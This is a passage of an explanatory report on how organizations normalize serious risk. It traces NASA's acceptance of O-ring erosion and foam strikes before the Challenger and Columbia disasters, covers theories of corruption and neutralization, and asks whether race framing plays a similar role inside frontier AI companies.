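# Normalization of risk inside organizations, from NASA to AI companies

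## What it means for a risk to become normal inside an organization

Normalization of risk is the process by which an organization comes to treat a serious danger as an ordinary part of its work. The people involved know about the danger, and often they have measured it, categorized it and discussed it, but they have stopped seeing it as a reason to halt. Scholars have looked for this process in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation, banking and health care, usually after a disaster or scandal made internal records available. Recently, a few have also looked for it in the companies that build the most capable AI.

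Bad people are often too few to explain how fraud or danger becomes normal inside an organization. *Business as usual*, a review article by Anand, Ashforth and Joshi on the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, describes frauds that needed the knowing cooperation of many employees, most of them respectable people who gave to charity and cared for their children. Nobody at NASA wanted to kill the seven astronauts aboard the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and the managers who approved the launch believed that it was safe. Outsiders who read the records afterwards saw crime at the companies and recklessness at NASA.

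### Vaughan: how danger comes to look acceptable

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist whose study of Challenger gave the field its main idea, began by looking for wrongdoing. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she remembers thinking that NASA had "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." Her existing theory of organizational misconduct was that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, their structure gives them the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. The presidential commission on the accident seemed to support this theory. It reported schedule pressure, broken rules, and managers who had kept from their superiors a late-night teleconference in which the contractor's engineers objected to the launch.

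Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial rule violations. In the thirteenth month of her research, as Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster*, she discovered that NASA's own rules allowed what she had taken for violations. She dropped her hypothesis and started again, reconstructing what the agency had decided about its booster rockets between 1977 and 1985. She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she attributed the accident to "mistake, not misconduct."

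The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual process by which people inside an organization come to accept a departure from a standard. At NASA, the departure was damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters, which engineers found after repeated flights and kept judging tolerable. This looked like deviance to outsiders, but the insiders were following procedure. The engineers who argued against Challenger's last launch had themselves written the risk assessments that cleared the earlier ones.

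The commission and NASA understood the word "catastrophe" differently. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the seals, and the commission took this for an alarm. Vaughan found that inside NASA the word was an official grade for ranking the effects of failures, and that more than 700 shuttle parts carried the same grade as the boosters. After years of use in paperwork, the word had lost its force. When managers and engineers wanted to convey real worry to each other, they said that they might have "a long day."

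Vaughan used three concepts to explain why nobody stopped, and thought none was enough alone. The production of culture is the way engineers and managers built a shared belief that the risk was acceptable, one decision at a time. The culture of production is the setting that made those decisions look sensible, since engineers learn in training and at work to expect tight budgets and deadlines and to compromise between these and safety. (Production pressure is a narrower term for pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors that makes it harder to stop for safety.) Structural secrecy is the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information from those who need it, without anyone hiding it. For example, NASA's launch review condensed a day of argument at the lowest level into ten minutes and two pages at the top.

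Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this account to AI companies and stress that it "does not require villains." They contrast it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a safety norm when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Fines and prosecutions may well deter people who calculate this way, but they do much less to deter people who think they are already following the rules.

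### Ashforth and Anand: how wrongdoing lasts

In 2003 the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand examined a different case, in which people do break the rules. They asked how corruption, which they defined as the misuse of authority for the gain of a person, a unit or a whole organization, becomes routine and continues after the people who began it have left. They named three processes. Institutionalization embeds a questionable decision in routines, so that people repeat it without thought. Rationalization gives those who take part a shared account that makes a questionable practice seem justified. Socialization leads newcomers to accept a practice and its justification.

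*Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas news release on Ashforth and Anand's model of corruption, includes Anand's example of a pharmacy chain that billed Medicare twice for every tenth claim. An official had noticed that Medicare wrongly refused about a tenth of claims and reasoned that double billing only recovered what the chain was owed. Long after he left, clerks still duplicated every tenth entry because that was how the job was done. Ashforth and Anand hold that corruption needs routines, a justification and the training of newcomers to last. Without routines it remains isolated individual acts, without a justification few people join in, and without training it ends when the people who started it leave.

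The two theories fit together, but each leaves a gap that matters for AI. In *Normalization of toxicity in organizations*, a study of why abusive workplaces endure, Mergen, Özbilgin and Tekeste (2026) point out that Vaughan's case was a technical one, with calculable risks and explicit norms. They also find that Ashforth and Anand treat competitive pressure as background and do not explain how it starts the three processes. Competition is the main pressure AI companies cite, and they have few explicit norms because developers of a new technology write its safety standards while already selling it. An AI company could therefore come to accept much more risk without breaking any rule. This report uses the wider term "normalization of risk" to cover cases with or without a broken rule.

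### Excuses that come before the act

The idea of rationalization comes from criminology. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, trace it to Edwin Sutherland, who argued in 1941 that managers talk themselves into white-collar crime, and to Donald Cressey, who studied embezzlers who told themselves they had "only borrowed the money." The sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) gave the idea its lasting form in *Techniques of Neutralization*, which is about juvenile delinquents.

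Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents still held the norms they broke. A leading theory of the time held instead that delinquents lived by an inverted code, in which whatever respectable people condemned was right. But many delinquents felt guilt or shame when the police caught them, and they admired honest people. They also had maxims against stealing from friends or vandalizing a church of their own faith, which would make little sense if they saw nothing wrong with theft or vandalism. The question then became how people manage to break norms they still hold.

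Few norms are absolute. Killing is forbidden, but soldiers may kill an enemy in combat, though not once he is a prisoner, and criminal law accepts pleas such as necessity and self-defense. Sykes and Matza argue that delinquents add exceptions that the law does not accept, and that having an excuse ready beforehand helps make the act possible. They use the term "neutralization" for a justification that lets people break a norm they still hold.

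Sykes and Matza sorted delinquents' excuses into five kinds. A boy may deny responsibility (he fell in with bad companions), deny the injury (the owner can afford it), deny the victim (the man had it coming), condemn those who condemn him (the police are corrupt), or appeal to a higher loyalty (he could not let down a friend). In denying responsibility, they wrote, the delinquent comes close to a "billiard ball" view of himself, in which outside forces push him around. They were interested in how this view deflected blame without attacking the norm, not in whether it was valid.

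Sykes and Matza acknowledged in 1957 that their evidence was thin, and much of it consisted of clinical impressions. Researchers have since found excuses for wrongdoing nearly everywhere, and Kaptein and van Helvoort sorted 1,251 of them into 60 types. This catalogue does not show whether excuses help cause the act, because people may think of them only afterwards. Sykes and Matza used "neutralization" for a justification that comes before the act and "rationalization" for one that follows it, but later writers, including Ashforth and Anand, use the words for both kinds.

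Ashforth and Anand's larger change was to treat the excuse as something a group shares. A delinquent has to persuade himself, but in a firm colleagues do much of the persuading, and they confirm the excuse to each other every time they use it. Anand told the University of Arkansas that outsiders often see through such stories at once, but that this hardly matters because what counts is "whether the group accepts them as valid." A person can keep ordinary morals at home and follow a narrower set at work that favors his own group. This may be why corrupt people "tend not to view themselves as corrupt," a line from the 2003 paper that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Blake Ashforth*.

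### Why the question arises at AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies have continued to build more capable models.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and that its own models might advance faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of its rival SpaceX.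 In a letter in the same filing, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

A share filing is weak evidence of what people inside a company believe, because securities law requires the company to list its risks and a long list protects it if things go wrong. Readers also disagree about the tone of Anthropic's filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Unprompted statements by staff are stronger evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI could kill humans within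 the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

To some outsiders this looks reckless. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of public figures objected in a joint statement that Anthropic warns of AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Read alongside the founders' letter, the statement raises the old puzzle of people who describe themselves as unusually careful doing what others call reckless.

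People who proceed usually justify it by describing AI development as a race that someone will win regardless, so that holding back only hands the lead to others. This race framing has a commercial version and a moral one. The commercial argument is that a company must keep up to survive. Mowshowitz, for example, reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. The moral argument is that the world is safer if careful people are at the front, so slowing down is irresponsible. Only the moral argument gives an employee who fears the technology a reason to feel right about building it.

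Companies have also published rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. These state which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards, and when the company would pause. Barkett and colleagues object that the same companies define, carry out and enforce these frameworks.

Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" is now also used for a separate subject. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies it to software vendors and users who grow careless about trusting AI output because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

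### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that race framing does inside AI companies what precedent did at NASA and shared excuses did in corrupt firms. At NASA, each safe return made the next launch look safer, until people honestly believed that the danger was small. Amodei does not say that the danger is small. If race framing normalizes anything at his company, it must do so while the stated risk stays high, by changing what people who know about the risk think it requires of them. This is closer to the excuses Sykes and Matza described than to the precedent Vaughan described. "Someone will build it anyway" is close to their denial of responsibility, in which a person sees himself as a billiard ball moved by outside forces, and "better us than them" is an appeal to a higher loyalty. Precedent may still be at work on a smaller scale, as each release without a disaster makes the next one easier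 to approve.

None of this would show that race framing is false. Rivals may really be about to build the same systems, just as bad companions may really have led a boy astray. Normalization concerns whether people still examine the claim, not whether it is true. Someone who treats race framing as an argument should be able to say what would change the conclusion, such as a finding so bad that the company would stop whatever its rivals did, and should sometimes act on such evidence. If race framing has become a rationalization in Ashforth and Anand's sense, new hires will be given it as settled, colleagues will dismiss objections as naive, and no warning sign will be enough to change the conclusion.

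Barkett and colleagues think the drift is already under way, and they draw their parallels from three famous disasters. They concede that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Vaughan's own experience suggests another reason for caution. She began her study of NASA with a theory that had worked well for other organizations. The published facts fitted it, but more than a year later she learned that it was wrong. Her earlier work on corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence had already led her to a rule that researchers should explain each case on its own evidence before comparing it with any other, because it "may not turn out to be an example of what we thought."

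## How NASA came to accept damage it had once treated as a warning

NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, designed the boosters on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the rubber seals in their joints. By 1984, engineers from both organizations were calculating how much of a seal could burn away before it leaked. The standard changed through decisions on individual flights, each of which looked reasonable compared with the one before, without anyone proposing the overall change.

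Vaughan found that the same sequence of decisions repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow and treated it as a sign of danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the booster could tolerate it and recommended flying. When the shuttle came home safely, their decision set a numerical precedent for acceptable damage. They then compared new damage with that number instead of the design, and if the damage was worse but had done no harm, they raised the number. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, likened NASA's past experience to an "elastic waistband."

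### The O-ring record

Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning propellant. The primary ring had to hold the pressure, and the secondary ring was its backup. Pressure in the motor built up within about six tenths of a second of ignition, so a ring that was slow to move into place might never seal.

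In 1977 a test showed that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close up. Thiokol's engineers did not think this mattered much, but engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed. In a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" because the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, found no reply to the memo. NASA and Thiokol did adopt larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the joint, and a review committee cleared the booster in September 1980.

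NASA graded shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it graded the joint 1R, which meant that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that the joint had a backup. According to the entry, nobody knew whether the backup would work once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall's managers concluded that it would not, and on 17 December 1982 they changed the grade to 1. The joint no longer met a NASA requirement that such systems survive a failure and still bring the crew home. A senior official, Michael Weeks, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied.

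The stricter grade changed little. People at NASA knew about it, but managers went on assuming that the secondary ring would work except in a rare worst case. Some documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. The Columbia board later wrote that NASA had lowered the joint's grade before Challenger, but the dated records in the commission's report show that NASA had raised it.

Damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when hot gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring. No recovered booster ever showed a deeper burn in a joint of this kind. Nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. For the next two years, these joints came back undamaged on every booster that NASA recovered.

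In February 1984 two joints on one flight came back burned, and this time engineers calculated a limit: a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from an O-ring that had already sealed. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away still held at about three times the pressure of a burning motor, which left a margin of 0.005 inch. The design had allowed no erosion, but at its top review on 30 March 1984 NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." A later test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing, made the margin look larger.

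Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to test the seal, but the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the test pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes focused hot gas on the rings. After the increase to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of missions had damage in the joints between segments. In the joint at the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. Thiokol and NASA engineers knew the cause but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal. Knowing the cause probably made the damage less alarming.

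On 24 January 1985, NASA launched a shuttle after three unusually cold nights, with the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the primary ring in two joints between segments and blackened the grease behind it over as much as 110 degrees of the circle. For the first time, a secondary ring was also affected by heat. In its review of the damage, Thiokol named temperature as a factor for the first time and warned that the same thing could happen on the next flight, but concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable." For NASA's top review two weeks later, an 18-page analysis was reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed the damage as acceptable partly because the joint had a backup, although NASA had officially ruled more than two years earlier that it did not.

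Thiokol then tested how fast O-rings spring back at different temperatures. Its engineers squeezed the rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart at about the speed a real joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In June 1985 engineers opened a booster nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inch of the ring, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had also burned the secondary O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, the formal designation for a problem serious enough to delay a launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and he later testified that the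 waiver also covered Challenger's flight.

When the commission asked what it meant to address a launch constraint, Mulloy said that he checked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base." Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the nozzle ring, which had exceeded the limit, had discredited the analysis behind it, and asked why anyone still trusted that analysis for the other joints. Mulloy defended the limit by saying that the older, weaker leak check had let a faulty seal through and that the other joints already had the stronger check.

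Some engineers had begun to see what was happening. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company had mistakenly chosen "to fly without fear of failure." Yet Boisjoly later said that he too had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, meaning conditions that earlier flights had covered. In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every incident to date. They recommended faster work on a fix and advised that flights could safely continue in the meantime.

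In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problem reports closed, and Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring reports. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, gave 17 reasons for closing them, including tests that nobody had done yet. The commission asked him why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," he said. On 23 January 1986 staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was an error and that he had already decided to keep the problem open. But the tracking system now showed no open constraint, so nobody raised one in the final checks for Challenger, which launched five days later.

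Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the engineers who saw this damage were not alarmed. The signals were often mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones and seemed to show that a repair had worked. Other signals were weak, such as the cold of January 1985, which looked like a freak event. Once damage became frequent, engineers saw it as routine and took it as proof that the booster was behaving as they had predicted.

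### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the Florida launch site the next morning was about 26°F. They asked to talk with NASA, and at 8:45 that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Many of them later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

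Boisjoly argued that cold could keep the rings from sealing in time. Cold rubber hardens, so pushing it into the gap is like pushing in a brick instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moved too slowly, gas would get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the joints below 53°F.

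Thiokol had taken the 53°F figure from the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, which also had the worst leakage past the rings. NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature. The original design gave no reason to accept 53°F either, because the rings had burned at that temperature. The objectors had based their limit on past flights, as everyone at NASA had learned to do, and this made their position easy to attack. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also passed a ring at 75°F, on a flight in October 1985. Boisjoly replied that the January damage had been far worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could not, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness."

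George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and asked whether he should wait until April. He later doubted that the remark about April had gone out over the line.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." The four executives agreed to recommend the launch, partly because of the test in which a ring with 0.125 inch missing had still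 sealed. When they came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The contractor normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it was not. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, and he said that he had noticed the reversal only several days later. Boisjoly had felt it at the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, explained why the engineers could not have met this demand. Challenger had six of these joints and five held, so if Boisjoly had claimed to prove that cold seals fail, those five would have shown that he was wrong. His evidence was that cold made failure more likely, but the managers wanted proof that the seals would fail.

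The earlier decisions help to explain the reversal. For two years, reviewers had declared eroded rings safe to fly, so safety had become the starting assumption, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to overturn it. Not all the witnesses remembered a confrontation. Hardy thought the discussion was like many others before launches, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level, and the two officials above him who made the final decision never heard of Thiokol's objection.

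The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss of Challenger to the seals between the two lowest segments of the right booster. The joints were at about 31°F when the shuttle lifted off.

### Vaughan's evidence

Vaughan at first read this history as a story of managers who gambled with other people's lives. The commission had the power to demand every document about the boosters, which gave her an archive that researchers on corporate misconduct rarely get. It included NASA's own papers and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed never testified in public.

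Vaughan began by coding the interviews by topic, her usual method, but abandoned this after a month because it separated people's statements from the order of events. She then went through the decisions in order, comparing what people said afterwards with what they had written at the time. She waited until 1992 to interview the five most important NASA managers, by which time she knew enough to ask questions the commission had not.

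Vaughan changed her mind in the thirteenth month because she learned how NASA used certain words. Commission members heard that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint and thought he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception to a rule after an extra review, and Vaughan concluded that a constraint was meant to trigger that review, not to stop the flight. Feynman was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other shuttle parts. She then found a NASA paper, written before the first flight, that required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks of each part were acceptable, so the phrase meant that they had followed the safety procedure.

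Vaughan thought the commission had erred for ordinary reasons. It had three months to finish, relied on staff to select documents and witnesses, and already knew that the launch had ended in disaster. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. The hearings therefore made it seem that engineers had opposed the launch and managers had supported it, when many of the engineers had also supported it and all of them had worked within the same system of accepted risk.

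Parts of the record fit her account less well. She stresses that in 1977 the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called "no change" to the joint unacceptable, not the joint itself, and that he later helped make the changes he wanted. But Ray also drafted the 1979 memo that rejected Thiokol's position outright. The waivers followed a procedure, but NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and officials there apparently never learned of this one. Marshall's own definition kept a constraint in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy expected the damage to recur and argued that it would stay within known limits.

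Before publishing, Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed. Some learned from it what had happened on the other ends of the call that night. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement shows that people who were there recognized the world she described, but it is weak support for her interpretation. She had concluded that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct, so they had little reason to complain.

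### What 24 safe flights could prove

Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull seem safer. A player who spins a six-chamber cylinder holding one bullet before each pull has a 58% chance of surviving three pulls, so surviving them is little evidence that the gun is safe. Both Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reject the comparison, because a roulette player knows he may die and NASA's engineers believed they had the problem under control. This is a fair point about the engineers' state of mind, but a run of safe flights is still weak evidence of safety.

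Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights can be checked. Suppose that every launch has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster and that launches do not affect each other. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. The highest loss rate that the record leaves open at the usual 95% level of confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05

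1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.883

*p* ≈ 0.117

The 24 safe flights were compatible with a loss rate of up to about 11.7%, or one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. If 5% of flights ended in a loss, there would still be a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, and at a 2% loss rate the chance would be 62%. Twenty-four flights were enough to rule out a loss rate of one in five, but too few to distinguish one in ten from one in a thousand.

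Even this calculation makes the argument look stronger than it was, because it treats Challenger's launch as one more flight like the others. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, so the only evidence about a launch at 31°F was the trend across warmer flights. The people on the teleconference missed that trend because they compared only the seven flights on which rings had suffered damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F and showed no pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. According to the Presidential Commission, rings had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

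In a 1989 article, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed the flights before Challenger using logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with another quantity, here temperature. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The University of Waterloo reprints the article's introduction to teach students what can go wrong when people judge a trend from part of the data.

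The estimated 13% chance of joint failure at 31°F is uncertain because it extends a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Taken at face value, it is higher than the worst average loss rate consistent with the 24 flights. It also implies an 87% chance that the joints would hold, so Challenger would probably have come back. NASA would then have had a successful launch at 31°F, and the next engineer to worry about the cold would have had to argue against that as well.

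### Foam

NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and return to flight. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a disaster, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). By the same arithmetic, those flights alone were compatible with a loss rate of up to about 3.4%. On the next flight, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had now lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8%.

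The foam had a history much like the O-rings'. The design did not allow for foam debris, but foam may have come off on every flight. The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles took damage from many causes, and NASA had budgeted from the start for replacing them, so engineers came to see foam strikes as another repair job. Large pieces of the bipod ramp, a block of foam near the struts joining the tank to the shuttle, had come off on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had usable images.

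After Challenger, NASA began labeling problems "in-family" if they fell within past experience and "out-of-family" if they did not. The labels were meant to direct attention to new problems, but they also drew attention away from familiar ones. NASA came to label foam strikes in-family, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted was an odd term for something that violated the shuttle's requirements.

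In October 2002 a large piece of bipod foam damaged a ring on one of the boosters. It was the first known loss of this foam in ten years. Managers had classed each earlier case as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. They set the deadline to address it after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's. Like Thiokol after the cold launch of 1985, they reasoned that the event was rare and nothing serious had followed.

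This time the warning came while the crew was still in orbit. Engineers who watched the launch film saw that the foam strike was larger than any before it, and they asked for military images of the wing. Shuttle managers called off an early request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They also told the team studying the damage to show a "mandatory need" for the images, without explaining how, but the team could not show one without the images themselves. Linda Ham, the head of the mission management team, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance matter. As on the night before the Challenger launch, the worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and past reviews had already declared the problem acceptable.

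By the time of the Columbia accident, the normalization had gone further in one respect. Several engineers had expressed mounting alarm in writing before Challenger, but the Columbia board found no similar series of memos about foam. A few days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said he doubted it could have been the cause. Vaughan recalls him saying, "We were comfortable with it."

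The board concluded that "the causes of the institutional failure responsible for Challenger have not been fixed." This conclusion does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and its chapter comparing the two accidents relies on her ideas. But the foam record is separate evidence, because it shows a different part of the shuttle, handled largely by different people, going through the same stages even after a disaster that everyone at NASA remembered.

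NASA did not accept every danger in this way. Over the same years it stopped flying, sometimes for months, to repair faulty wiring and cracked metal parts, because engineers could see how those faults would destroy a shuttle. The danger from eroded O-rings and falling foam was ambiguous. Shuttles kept returning safely despite the damage, and each return made the danger look smaller.

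## How competition and deadlines shape decisions without rule-breaking

NASA could have stopped flying in 1984 or 1985 to redesign the booster joint, as it did after Challenger. Safe returns explain why engineers judged each flight acceptable, but not why stopping seemed out of proportion to the problem or why nobody outside the engineers' group made them stop. Vaughan attributes the reluctance to stop to the culture of production, in which everyone took tight budgets and schedules for granted, and the lack of outside intervention to structural secrecy.

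### The amoral calculator

Vaughan first applied to Challenger a theory of corporate crime that started from competition. In 1981, while revising her dissertation, she noticed that her material fitted the sociologist Robert Merton's explanation of crime by individuals. Merton held that people are more likely to break rules when their society urges them to succeed but gives them too few legitimate ways to do it. Vaughan applied this idea to organizations. Her theory, published in 1983, explains their rule-breaking by competition for scarce resources, opportunity and weak regulation. It also covers universities that break recruiting rules to win games and police departments that break the law to make arrests that bring in funding.

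The theory does not specify what a manager is thinking when he breaks a rule. Regulators and many scholars assume he is an "amoral calculator" who breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a safety test, with a 10% risk of a $50 million fine. The expected penalty is $5 million, so a calculating manager skips the test. To deter him, the regulator would have to more than double the expected penalty by raising the fine, the chance of catching him, or both.

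Some famous cases fit this model. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes American executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment and admitted knowing it was illegal and harmful. It also cites Ford's documents on the Pinto, which compared the cost of a safer design with a dollar value for the lives lost without it. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow, General Motors rejected its engineers' warnings that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilizing bar. His *Normal Accidents* (1999) mentions both cars.

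Vaughan thinks scholars generalized too quickly from such cases. The criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. Sally Simpson, who interviewed managers, concluded that most of them "do not think in deterrence terms." Public bodies may behave differently from for-profit companies, so Grabosky's count is a poor guide to how often companies weigh costs and benefits before breaking rules. Statistical studies link competition and financial strain to lawbreaking, but they compare whole companies, so they would show the same link whether managers weighed the odds or simply absorbed the pressure around them.

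### Pressure that nobody has to mention

NASA's production pressure began with how it justified the shuttle to Congress. In the 1970s, as the Apollo program ended and NASA's budget shrank, the agency said the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying many missions a year and carrying satellites for paying customers. The agency's survival then depended on launching on schedule. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed NASA's leaders for speeding up the schedule without providing the resources for it. Vaughan puts more of the responsibility on the White House and Congress, which set the budgets.

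By the 1980s, engineers on the boosters had to meet the exacting technical standards of the Apollo years, keep to cost and schedule, and follow a growing number of procedures, because NASA now contracted out much of the work and needed rules to supervise it. Vaughan argues that these demands supported each other. Quantitative analysis convinced the engineers that the joint was an acceptable risk, the schedule discouraged the long halt that more testing would have required, and following every procedure reassured them that they had done the job properly.

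A booster manager told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, and that did not have serious economic consequences. The booster project's chief engineer remembered that nobody had thought the joint was the best design, but a redesign would cost money and take time, so anyone who wanted one had to show that the joint was unsafe to fly.

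These managers did think about money, but they never set it against deaths because they had already concluded that the joint would hold. The amoral calculator would know that people may die and decide that the gain is worth it. Vaughan says that production pressure affected the managers "at a prerational level," meaning that it influenced which problems seemed urgent before anyone weighed options.

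On the evening before the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineers who wanted to stop it knew that long and expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so they set themselves a deadline to finish before then. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without reviewing them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that undercut the engineers' argument, and they attacked it more harshly than usual because so much depended on the schedule. The engineers' haste had weakened their case, and Vaughan sees production pressure in both that haste and the managers' harsh response.

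The pressure returned after both accidents. Congress increased NASA's funding after Challenger and later cut it, and a new administrator introduced the slogan "faster, better, cheaper." After Columbia, investigators told NASA that its deadline-driven culture had contributed to the disaster, and on 16 December 2003 the agency invited bids to analyze and fix that culture. It gave bidders until 6 January, then extended the deadline by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months.

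### Why warnings did not reach people who could act

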